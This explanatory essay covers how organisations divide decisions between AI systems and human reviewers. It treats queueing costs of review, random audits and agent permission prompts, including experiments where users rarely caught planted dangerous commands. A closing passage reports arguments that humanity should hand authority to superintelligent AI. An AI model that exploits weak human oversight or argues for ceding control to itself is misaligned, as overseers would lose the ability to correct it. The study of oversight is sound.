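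Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the final results as "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer interval cancers, but that difference could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could. The trial therefore shows that dropping most second readings when radiologists use this software does not make interval cancers much more common, but not that it reduces them.

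The trial dropped second readings and also showed radiologists risk scores and marks on suspicious areas. This information presumably helped them find more cancers, since dropping second readings can't explain the increase. A hospital that only dropped the second readings shouldn't expect the same result.

Finding more cancers is also not always a benefit. The extra cancers included 23 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and in some cases would never have caused harm. About half of these were high-grade, the kind more likely to become dangerous. The software also costs money, and Lång and colleagues note that its cost-effectiveness depends on what happens to patients later. They tested one AI system at one centre, where most radiologists were experienced, and they warn that radiologists may rely on the software too much as they get used to it.

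The first table leaves open whether mammograms with low scores need a reader at all. Radiologists would have spent about 600 hours on the 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, and they found six cancers. The trial can't settle this because every mammogram had at least one reader. If a radiologist's time cost €100 an hour (an invented figure), each of those cancers would have cost about €10,000 to find. By the break-even rule, the reading would then be worthwhile if finding a cancer at screening instead of later was worth more than €10,000.

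### When the estimates are wrong

The rule depends on accurate numbers, which organisations often don't have. A system's scores may be poorly calibrated, or become so when the cases change. If the scores imply a 1% risk of error but the true risk is 5%, a firm with a break-even point of 1.7% will skip checks that would each have gained it $10 on average. Agarwal and colleagues could calibrate GPT-4o's estimates because they had the correct answers to almost 42,000 statements. An employer that has just bought a program for screening applicants has no such set of answers.

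Some systems don't measure how uncertain their decisions are. Michigan's rule for unanswered questionnaires, for example, didn't mark any fraud finding as less certain than another, so a policy of reviewing only uncertain cases would have sent none of them to a person.

The loss from an error is often uncertain too, and the organisation that pays for the review may not be the one that suffers the loss. Suppose a wrong shift costs the shop €10 and the sales assistant €40. If each check costs 50 cents and corrects 60% of errors, checking is worthwhile for the shop only when the risk of an error exceeds 8.3%. Including the sales assistant's loss lowers that threshold to 1.7%. A shop that counts only its own losses will therefore skip many checks that would benefit the shop and its staff overall.

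Even with good scores, some errors happen in cases where the software appears confident. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of the mammography software used in MASAI with a newer one, on past screening data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, stayed at about 45%. Some interval cancers aren't visible at screening, but Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

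To find such errors, an organisation also has to send people a random sample of the decisions that the software made alone, because the cases people already review are the uncertain ones. Most of these extra checks lose money by the break-even rule, since each is unlikely to find an error, but they show whether the thresholds are in the right place.

The sample can be fairly small. If reviewers notice 60% of errors and find none in 300 random checks, the organisation can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1.7%. At $5 each, the checks cost $1,500. If the rate were 4%, reviewers would find about seven errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a thousand. For a system that makes 100,000 such decisions a year, a 4% error rate means 4,000 errors, which cost $2 million at $500 each. In Michigan, where most findings were wrong, ten random checks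 would almost certainly have revealed the problem, as long as the reviewers had contacted the claimants and not just reapplied the software's rules.

A single random sample can still miss a problem that affects few people. Suppose a faulty rule gets every case wrong for one type of worker, who accounts for 0.5% of decisions. Under the same assumptions, 300 checks have a 41% chance of finding none of these errors, so drawing a separate sample from each type of case is safer. It also makes sense to hide the software's answer until the reviewer has decided, because people in the fact-checking experiment put in the least effort when the AI seemed sure. In a random audit of automatic decisions, the AI would seem sure in nearly every case.

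An organisation doesn't have to know in advance where the errors are. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies a firm that uses AI to estimate averages, such as the typical answer to each question in a customer survey, and pays people to correct the estimates. If all questions are equally important and cost the same to check, the best number of human answers for each is proportional to the square root of the variation that the AI's predictions leave unexplained. A question with four times as much unexplained variation should get twice as many human answers.

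The firm doesn't know these amounts at the start, but each human answer corrects an estimate and helps the firm judge how reliable the AI is on that question. The method uses this to choose which question should get the next human answer. To reach the same accuracy as an even split, it needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers in simulations and at most 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 questions. The advantage was larger in scenarios where the researchers made the questions differ more in importance, cost and difficulty. A firm whose tasks are all fairly similar therefore loses little by spreading its checks evenly.

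## What happens when decisions wait for human approval?

The break-even rule counts delay as one of the downsides of a review. The delay depends on how busy the reviewers are, and it grows much faster than their workload. If every review takes ten minutes, a case waits an average of 20 minutes for its turn when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and more than an hour and a half at 95%.

### Why waits grow faster than the workload

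Cases seldom arrive at regular intervals. When several come in together, the reviewer falls behind and can catch up only between new cases. A reviewer at 80% utilisation has 12 spare minutes in every hour, so half an hour of backlog takes about two and a half hours to clear. At 95%, the reviewer has only three spare minutes an hour, and the same backlog takes about ten hours.

A short calculation gives the average wait. A case that joins the queue has to wait for the rest of the review in progress and for the reviews of all the cases ahead of it. Let *u* be utilisation, *W* the average wait and *R* the average time left on a review in progress. The reviewer is busy with probability *u*, so the review in progress adds *uR* to the wait. The queue holds, on average, as many cases as arrive during one wait, and reviewing them takes *uW*. So

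*W* = *uR* + *uW*, which gives *W* = *u*/(1 − *u*) × *R*

A reviewer who goes from being busy 80% of the time to 95% does about a fifth more work, but cases wait almost five times as long. The wait grows with the factor *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and that factor rises from 4 to 19.

*R* depends on how much review times vary. If every review takes ten minutes, a case that arrives during one has to wait another five minutes on average for it to end. Suppose instead that half the reviews take one minute and half take 19. The average is still ten minutes, but the long reviews fill 95% of the reviewer's working time, so a new case is much more likely to arrive during a long one, and *R* rises to about nine minutes. In general, *R* is *m*(1 + *c*²)/2, where *m* is the average review time and *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their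 average. This gives the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

*W* = *u*/(1 − *u*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *m*

| Utilisation | *u*/(1 − *u*) | Average wait if every review takes 10 minutes | Average wait if half take 1 minute and half take 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 20 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 45 minutes | 1 hour 21 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 1 hour 35 minutes | 2 hours 52 minutes |
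| 99% | 99 | 8 hours 15 minutes | 14 hours 56 minutes |

The formula assumes that one reviewer, or one team acting as a unit, handles one case at a time, and that cases arrive independently. Waits are longer if cases come in bursts, such as at the end of the month.

### How faster work can mean longer waits

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses this formula to explain how AI can reduce the work in each task and still lengthen the queue. In its example, a task done by hand takes one hour on average, with little variation (*c*² = 0.10). With AI, software drafts the work and a person spends half an hour checking it. In 15% of cases the person misses an error, and the same team later spends more than two hours, on average, fixing it. AI-drafted work therefore takes 0.85 hours of human time on average, but that time varies far more (*c*² = 1.25).

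| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait, manual work | Average wait, AI-drafted work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 hours | 0.71 hours |
| 0.76 | about 1.74 hours | about 1.74 hours |
| 0.9 | 4.95 hours | 3.11 hours |
| 1.0 | grows without limit | 5.42 hours |

When the team has plenty of spare time, occasional long repairs delay other tasks by more than the faster checks speed them up. The time saved on each task matters more when the team is nearly overloaded. For example, at 0.9 tasks an hour, AI lowers utilisation from 90% to about 77%.

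These waits don't include the work itself. At 0.5 tasks an hour, a task takes about 1.55 hours from arrival to completion with or without AI, because AI saves nine minutes of work but adds about as much waiting. The firm still saves nine minutes of paid time on each task, so whether AI helps at this load depends on whether the firm cares more about labour costs or speed.

If all tasks are alike, a team can always get the shortest wait by using AI for either all of them or none. AI can still help a team that can't keep up manually. If 1.1 tasks arrive each hour, the queue will grow forever unless the team sends more than 61% of them through AI. In practice, some tasks suit AI better than others, so a firm might do best to use it only for the routine ones.

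A firm also has to count the repairs to know which side of the crossing point it is on. If customers or another department deal with the errors, the team's records will show the half-hour checks but not the extra work.

### Why busy reviewers check less

Reviewers don't have to spend the same time on every draft. Bartolucci and Vivo work out how long a reviewer should spend on a draft that seems to have a given chance of containing an error. Let *K* be the loss if the error gets through, *κ* the rate at which checking reduces the risk, and *θ* the cost of an hour of checking, which comes from the delay to everything else in the queue. The reviewer should stop when more checking would cost more in delay than it prevents in errors. This happens when the remaining risk has fallen to

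*π*\* = *θ*/(*κK*)

The reviewer does not check a draft that starts below this threshold. A longer queue raises *θ*, which raises the threshold, so the reviewer passes more drafts unchecked and spends less time on the others.

The same thing can happen when the number of drafts stays the same but risky ones become more common. In another example from Bartolucci and Vivo, the riskier mix needs more checking and more repairs, so the average wait rises from 0.75 to 1.76 hours, and the threshold for checking a draft rises from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 50% chance of error gets about 46 minutes of checking before the change and about 13 after it. A draft with a 20% chance of error goes from 19 minutes to none.

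The numbers in this model are illustrative, not data from a workplace. The model shows that people may check less under pressure without being lazy or careless. But as with the break-even rule, the threshold will be too high if *K* leaves out harm to people outside the firm, such as job applicants.

Some field evidence suggests that people check less when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical study of how institutions can keep up with AI-written submissions, cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. These examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

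### Changing the threshold as the backlog grows

An organisation can also set this threshold deliberately. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) study a system in which software gives each case a risk score and either decides it or escalates it, which means sending it to a person. They prove that the best rule is to escalate when

expected loss if the software decides ≥ cost of the review + cost of the extra delay to other cases

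In one simulation, a case with a score *s* between 0 and 1 has an expected loss of 50*s*² if the software decides it, and a human review adds a loss of 2. If reviewing one more case would delay no others, the system should escalate every case that scores above 0.2. If the queue is so long that another case would add 6 in losses from delay, the threshold rises to 0.4.

The software can also become less reliable, for example because the cases change. Suppose the same score now means twice the expected loss. With delay costs still at 6, the threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.28, and people see more cases. This differs from Bartolucci and Vivo's result because each score now means a higher expected loss, whereas in their example high-risk drafts only became more common. Wang and Rachev also have to assume that the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion, because otherwise the threshold can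 rise here too.

In one simulation, ten cases a minute arrived at a system with five reviewers, who could together handle six a minute. A threshold determined which cases went to them. Adjusting it for both the backlog and the software's reliability led to severe errors in 2.5% of cases, compared with 4.7% when it was adjusted only for the backlog. Total costs were just 4% lower. A fixed threshold cost more than twice as much as either, but this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of adjusting it. Under the fixed threshold, the reviewers had an average of 0.22 cases between them, so they were mostly idle while errors got through. A lower fixed threshold would probably have done better.

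Adjusting the threshold works only up to a point. If a safety standard requires people to review every case above a certain risk, and those cases arrive faster on average than people can review them, no policy can meet the standard and stop the queue from growing indefinitely. Suppose ten cases arrive a minute and the software malfunctions a fifth of the time. The standard requires people to review 90% of cases during malfunctions and 50% the rest of the time. They must then review an average of 5.8 cases a minute, just under their limit of six. If the 50% rises to 60%, the average becomes 6.6 a minute, and the backlog grows by an average of 36 cases an hour.

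Even 5.8 cases a minute would keep the reviewers busy 97% of the time, and their decisions might come too late to be useful. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI systems that act on their own, compares the expected wait with how long an action can still be undone. If a bank can recall a payment only within an hour and a reviewer takes three hours to reach it, the review can't prevent the loss. The bank could hold payments until someone approves them, but then every good payment would wait three hours too.

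### How people respond when AI asks permission

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as editing files and running commands. Many ask for permission as they go. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, a 2026 Anthropic study, analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and a typical session had about four rounds of instructions. If half of those 40 or so actions needed approval and the user took two minutes to notice and answer each request, the agent would spend about 40 minutes waiting.

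Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. This doesn't prove that they approve without reading, because most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse some things.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. By the break-even rule, this drop means the risk must be more than three times as high for asking a person to be worthwhile.

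The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone who could lose real work. Anthropic also sells the product, and it published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the fall during the session, since the setting was the same throughout, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others.

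Many users stop approving each step as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. They seem to shift from approving actions in advance to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

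People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked (32% of interruptions). This is often the kind of soft information that makes a person's involvement useful. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But the data don't measure how many harmful actions people missed while watching. The comparison is also between users with different amounts of experience, and people who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the beginning.

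Watching is a reasonable substitute for approval only if people can undo what they failed to stop. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, about 0.8% seemed to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, often without seeing the whole system, so the figure is rough. It still suggests that an organisation could require approval for the few irreversible actions and let the rest go ahead.

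### The queue for code review

Software companies have had a similar problem on a larger scale. When a developer proposes a change to a program, a colleague traditionally reads it before it becomes part of the product. AI now lets developers write changes much faster, but their colleagues still have to read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed changes per engineer within a year. The company had roughly reached that goal by April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

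Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to handle. For a reviewer who had spent 45% of their available time on reviews, doubling the load would raise that to 90%, and the queueing factor would rise from about 0.8 to 9. Anyone who had spent more than half their available time on reviews could have kept up only by spending less time on each change. The company moved much of the reviewing to software, and within months of the announcement automated reviews covered more changes than human reviews did. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

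This is what Bartolucci and Vivo's model would predict, although He and colleagues didn't measure how busy the reviewers were. Developers had to undo or fix changes about as often as before, so the reduced human review didn't visibly increase errors. Perhaps the automated reviews made up for it, or many of the human reviews had never caught much. Some problems, such as code that nobody on the team understands, may also take longer to show up than the study lasted.

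Evidence on delays is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in public software projects on GitHub, changes written by AI agents went through faster than human ones in every month studied. But more of the agents' changes received no review, so some of the speed may have come from skipping that step. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that AI involvement in reviews was associated with shorter delays in projects that had adopted AI gradually or adopted agents quickly, but with longer delays in projects that had quickly adopted earlier language models. Neither comparison can separate the effect of AI from differences between the projects or the changes.

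Automated review alone doesn't seem to be enough. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Those who used AI to review code did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume, perhaps because much of the remaining work is harder to automate. In the survey, 71% of developers agreed that their reviews had shifted towards questions such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. These are developers' own impressions, and only about 9% of those invited gave usable answers.

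### How to shorten the queue, and what it costs

Hiring more reviewers shortens waits sharply because each reviewer is busy less of the time. Suppose one reviewer is busy 95% of the time with reviews that average ten minutes but vary widely (*c*² = 1). Cases wait over three hours on average. If a second reviewer works from the same queue, the average wait falls to about three minutes, but both reviewers are idle more than half the time. Larger teams can keep waits short with less idle time. When five reviewers share a queue and are each busy 80% of the time, cases wait less than six minutes on average, compared with 40 minutes for a single reviewer who is equally busy.

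Adding reviewers or cutting their load helps only temporarily if the work keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers would offset only 2.6 years of growth, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load would offset only 11.4 years. The 30% growth rate is an assumption, and an organization that controls its own caseload, such as a hospital with a fixed number of patients, may never face it.

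Escalating fewer cases costs nothing in salaries but lets more errors through. The loss can be small because the least risky cases take up as much of the queue as the others. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, checking the riskiest 1,500 was worthwhile. Suppose the reviewers have time for 1,600. Checking 1,500 keeps them busy 94% of the time, and the queueing factor is 15. If they skip 220 of the cases with a 5% risk, utilisation drops to 80% and the factor to 4. They miss about seven errors that they would have corrected, which reduces the net gain from checking by about $2,200. The firm should skip these cases if faster answers for everyone else are worth more than that.

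Developers can also reduce reviewers' work by checking their changes before submitting them. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, steps that moved work to developers and their tools were among the most helpful, along with more organisational support for reviewing. Newman and colleagues recommend that developers go through a round of AI review first. This helps the company only if it takes developers less time than it saves reviewers.

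Approving requests in batches reduces interruptions. If a manager needs five minutes to turn to a request and five to decide it, ten requests take 100 minutes separately but 55 together. But if the requests arrive an hour apart, the first has to wait nine hours for the last. An AI agent can avoid this wait by presenting all its intended steps at the start. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a feature that lets users edit and approve a whole plan and still interrupt the work later. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than single commands, though plans may simply need changing more often. But someone who approves a plan to "clean up old files" hasn't yet seen which files the agent will delete.

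Limits on incoming volume protect reviewers most directly, but some people then have to wait or go without. In 2026, according to Naito, the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Such a limit stops reviewers' load from growing with each author's output, but the load can still grow if more people submit or each submission takes longer to check. It also treats a careful researcher with three finished papers the same as someone who generated three in an afternoon. Naito suggests limiting the total review time that submissions need instead of their number, and letting people exceed the limit if they accept a longer wait. Under Naito's assumptions, this would typically keep the load manageable for three years longer than adding reviewers alone. It would also be harder on people who need a quick decision, such as an inventor who needs a patent before investors will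 fund the work.

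## Does having a say matter even when the machine decides better?

Escalating fewer cases shortens the queue for human approval, but it also leaves people with less say. Their say can matter even when the software decides better than they would. People may cooperate with a system only if they have some influence over it, so giving them a say can improve the results. They may also value having a say for its own sake, whatever it does to the results.

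An employer who needs only cooperation can try other ways to get it, such as paying staff to follow the program. But if a sales assistant values being asked about the rota, the employer harms the assistant by no longer asking, even if the rota improves, and that harm reduces the joint surplus.

### Why people accept an algorithm they can adjust

People who see an algorithm make mistakes often stop using it, even after seeing it outperform a person. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers a little.

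In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts and was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy, and most had to choose in advance between their own estimates and the model's. The model was chosen by 32% of those who couldn't change its estimates and 76% of those who could adjust each one by up to 10 points.

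The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

People wanted some control over the model but hardly seemed to care how much. In both experiments, those who could adjust the model made smaller errors on average, because more of them relied on it.

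In a third experiment, people tried one method and then chose a method for a second round of estimates. Those who chose the model alone were off by 18.2 points on average, and those who relied on themselves by 24.5. People who adjusted the model by up to 10 points were off by 17.9, and those who adjusted it freely by 20.3. Because people chose their own methods, this comparison is less reliable than one with random assignment.

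The figures still give a rough idea of when adjustments are worth allowing. If 47% of people use a fixed model and the rest rely on their own judgment, the average error is about 21.5 points. If allowing small adjustments raises the share who use the model to 70%, the error falls to about 19.9. But if those 70% adjust it freely, the error is about 21.5 again, the same as with the fixed model.

An employer who can require people to use the model may not need to let them adjust its forecasts. In the third experiment's first round, people who had to use the model unchanged were more accurate than those who could adjust it freely, though less satisfied. Dietvorst and colleagues also note that tight limits on adjustments could reduce accuracy when people know something important that the model doesn't. Their participants had no such knowledge, and none of the experiments used professional forecasters.

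Having a say also makes people more likely to accept forecasts from another person. In a further experiment, permission to adjust forecasts by up to five points raised the share of people who accepted the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who accepted another person's from 21% to 41%.

### Workers who could ignore the advice

Workers can often agree to use a system and then not follow its recommendations. Kawaguchi (2021), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, studied this at a company that runs drinks vending machines in and around Tokyo. Each week an algorithm chose which drinks each machine should stock, using estimates updated with the previous week's sales. In simulations, this increased revenue.

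In the field experiment, the workers who stocked the machines did not, on average, follow the algorithm's advice. Kawaguchi then fed the workers' own sales forecasts into the algorithm. According to HKUST (2023), Kawaguchi's university, this made workers slightly more willing to follow the advice. The effect was larger among experienced workers and those with more authority to decide for themselves.

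Kawaguchi's workers had their say before the algorithm made its recommendation, whereas the people in the forecasting experiments changed the model's answer afterwards. We can't tell from the increase in cooperation whether the workers cooperated more because someone had listened to them or just because the advice was now closer to what they already believed.

They themselves gave a more practical reason for ignoring the advice. HKUST (2022) reports that they mainly blamed the extra work, even though they had a financial incentive to increase sales. If that was the real reason, paying them for the time it takes to swap drinks might work better than asking for their forecasts.

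Later research has found other reasons why people resist advice. *Algorithm Aversion* found that ride-hailing drivers were less likely to go where an algorithm sent them if the advice contradicted their own experience of that place and time, or if other drivers were doing something else. People may also follow good advice too slowly to save time. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* describes an experiment with about 400 participants, who were reluctant to use an algorithm's recommendations to make fast decisions. The researchers think workers need time to see that an algorithm performs well.

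*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) suggests that people may overrule algorithms to look skilled. In its model, skilled workers know more than the algorithm and should sometimes overrule it, while less skilled workers should always follow it. Because overruling the algorithm looks like a sign of skill, less skilled workers do it too, and their forecasts get worse. Giving these workers more freedom to adjust forecasts would give them more chances to do this, which makes adjustments look less attractive. The model is theoretical, but a field experiment on an online labour platform has since found that concern about their image can deter people from using AI at work.

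Algorithm aversion is also far from universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experts gave the algorithm's advice less weight. People may find it easier to take advice from a machine than to let it replace their judgement, which would help explain why the right to make small adjustments makes such a difference.

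### Being heard after the decision

If people wanted a say only to change the outcome, they would gain nothing from speaking once it was settled. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, tested this with 179 students who had to meet a goal in a work task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all.

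Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. The students' sense of control explained only part of the effect of being heard. Lind and colleagues concluded that people care about influencing a decision, but also about something else, such as being treated as a member of the group whose opinion counts.

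People may benefit from having the chance to speak even if they don't use it. In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 students, having the chance to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. For the chain of shops, this suggests that a complaints line could be valuable to staff who never call it, so a low number of calls would be a poor reason to close it.

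These results also show how an employer could misuse voice, by inviting comments on a rota that nobody intends to change so that the procedure seems fairer. Short experiments with students can't show how long this would work. A sales assistant who has complained about the same shift for a year without result has much better evidence of whether their opinion counts than a student who spoke once.

### What people give up to keep a decision

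*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measures in money how much having a say is worth to someone, which ratings of fairness don't show. People usually keep a decision partly because they expect a better result, so the experiment has to separate the value of the result from the value of making the decision.

In the first part, a participant called the principal could keep a decision or hand it to another participant, the agent. Whoever had the decision chose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort raised the chance of success. The two could prefer different projects. The principal stated how much effort they would make if they kept the decision, and the least effort the agent would have to make for them to hand it over.

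At that minimum, the principal should be indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. Each option is then a gamble with known odds and payoffs. In the second part, no decision was attached to either gamble, and the principals stated the smallest certain payment they would accept in place of each.

In an invented example, a principal who keeps a decision has a 50% chance of €80. They will hand the decision to an agent only if the agent makes enough effort to give them at least a 60% chance of €80, so they treat keeping the decision with a 50% chance as equal to giving it up for a 60% chance. Later, the principal values the same gambles with no right to decide attached, at €36 for the 50% chance and €42 for the 60% chance. The right to decide must have made up the €6 difference, which is about 17% of the value of the 50% gamble.

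The average premium in the actual experiment was also about 17%. Dislike of risk doesn't explain it, because the same person valued both gambles. Overconfidence probably doesn't either, because effort determined the odds and the participants knew them. The hiring managers' overrides, by contrast, may have come from too much faith in their own judgement.

When other researchers repeated the experiment in France and Japan, people in both countries placed extra value on keeping a decision, but there was no sign that this came from a desire for power over the other person or independence from them. In an experiment with teams, those that agreed easily placed little or no extra value on keeping a decision, while those that had trouble agreeing placed a very high value on it.

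The principal in these experiments is more like the shop manager than the sales assistant, because the principal also decides for someone else. The premium might help explain why managers keep making decisions themselves when software decides better. It counts as a benefit to the manager, but the staff may lose more from worse hours than the manager gains from moving shifts by hand.

An organisation also can't add the experiment's 17% premium to its own calculations, because a gamble in a laboratory is weak evidence of what a nurse would give up to control a treatment decision, or what a claimant would give up to have a person hear their case. The experiment does show that people can place a positive but limited value on deciding, since the principals were willing to hand over the decision if the agent made enough effort.

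### When workers prefer the algorithm

Wanting a say is different from wanting a human to decide. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Fifty workers collected products from the shelves, following lists of about 20 items. Half got their lists by scanning a barcode and believed an algorithm had assigned the lists, while the other half got theirs from a person.

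In fact, the same algorithm assigned all the lists. The person secretly followed its instructions, according to Olin Blog, which is published by the business school of one of the universities involved. This let the researchers test the effect of workers' beliefs about who was in charge without changing how the lists were assigned.

The workers who believed an algorithm was in charge thought the process was fairer and worked 17.9% faster. They were still 15.6% faster after the researchers adjusted for differences in workers, time of day and workload. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* adds that the gain was largest among workers who cared most about fairness. Fifty workers is a small sample, but a second field experiment had similar results. In two online experiments, Americans who imagined doing the job also thought the algorithm was fairer.

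Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* explains that Bai attributes the extra output to this sense of fairness. A person who hands out work can give the easy lists to friends, and workers may suspect favouritism even where there is none. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that workers always want a human in charge. We can learn much less from it about worker voice, because neither group could influence or challenge its lists.

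Workers can also react badly to the same kind of label. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2021) found that feedback from AI improved employees' performance, but telling them it came from AI offset the benefit. The reactions may differ because feedback is a judgement of how good someone is at their job, whereas a list of products to collect is not.

An algorithm may not treat workers well even if they feel it treats them fairly. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, had 382 people work in the video game Minecraft. Each spent three ten-minute rounds trying to make a pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and they earned 0, 20 or 50 cents.

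| Manager | Average pay per round | Sense of fairness, compared with a human manager | Motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | | |
| Human with advice from the rule-based AI | 26 cents | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| AI that followed rules based on progress in the task | 18 cents | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| AI that learned from people's ratings of game videos | 11 cents | Lower | Lower |

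The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than human managers, but its workers felt no less fairly treated. They seemed to take a low rating less personally than workers with human managers did. The AI also paid well below what workers thought they deserved. The ratings they gave themselves would have earned them about 28 cents on average.

The study had no correct ratings to compare these with, so the human managers may have been generous. Even so, the result gives employers reason to be cautious about judging a system by how fair their staff think it is. Dong and colleagues point out that anger at a manager normally helps limit exploitation. The participants also could not talk to each other, so they could not discover, as workers in a real firm might, that a whole group was earning less.

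### Scores that workers can challenge

People may be more willing to accept an automated decision if a person can correct it. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people to imagine that a city was looking for illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated a person working with an AI system as more capable and better intentioned than a fully automated system. Those who thought the decision-maker was capable and honest also tended to see the process as fair.

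Two earlier studies, including one by Yurrita, found no clear difference in how fair people thought the two arrangements were. In both, the person only supervised the system's decisions or checked the ones it was unsure about. Merely having a human present may therefore do little to make people feel a decision is fair.

Pay can depend on how British call centres judge their staff. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of each worker's calls, but many centres now use software that analyses every call and scores the emotions in it. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% were under constant voice recording, which typically includes this kind of analysis.

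Pannini and Benassi also interviewed union representatives at eight call centres. The representatives said the scores could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. Some workers had seen their scores fall without knowing why. Representatives suspected that the software marked people down for their accent or tone of voice, although managers and suppliers usually said it analysed only the technical content of the calls.

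In some centres, workers can easily ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, while in others this is difficult. Workers seemed to feel less negative about the software where they could challenge a score more easily and a manager could correct it. This finding comes from interviews with a small number of union representatives, not from the survey. Centres that allow challenges may also treat their staff better in other ways, which could explain the difference.

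The call-centre and warehouse results are compatible. A warehouse worker with a bad list has a slow half hour and then gets another list. A call-centre worker with a bad score can lose money, and may know something about the call that the software missed, such as that the customer was already furious about a bill. The call-centre worker therefore has more to gain from a review, which might correct the score and would require someone to listen.

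Many managers had a limited understanding of how the software reached its scores, according to Pannini and Benassi. A manager who can change a score but can't tell whether it is wrong can listen to the worker's objection but can do little to correct the error. Several representatives also wanted a say in whether and how the centre used the software at all, which is a matter for collective consultation rather than the review of single calls.

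### The dispute over systems more capable than people

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much larger version of the same question. The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic. According to Mills's sources, some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people.

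Supporters of handing control to AI argue that once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to do so becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer. This argument treats human control as valuable only for its results. Critics reply that handing over some decisions puts people on a slippery slope to giving up their free will.

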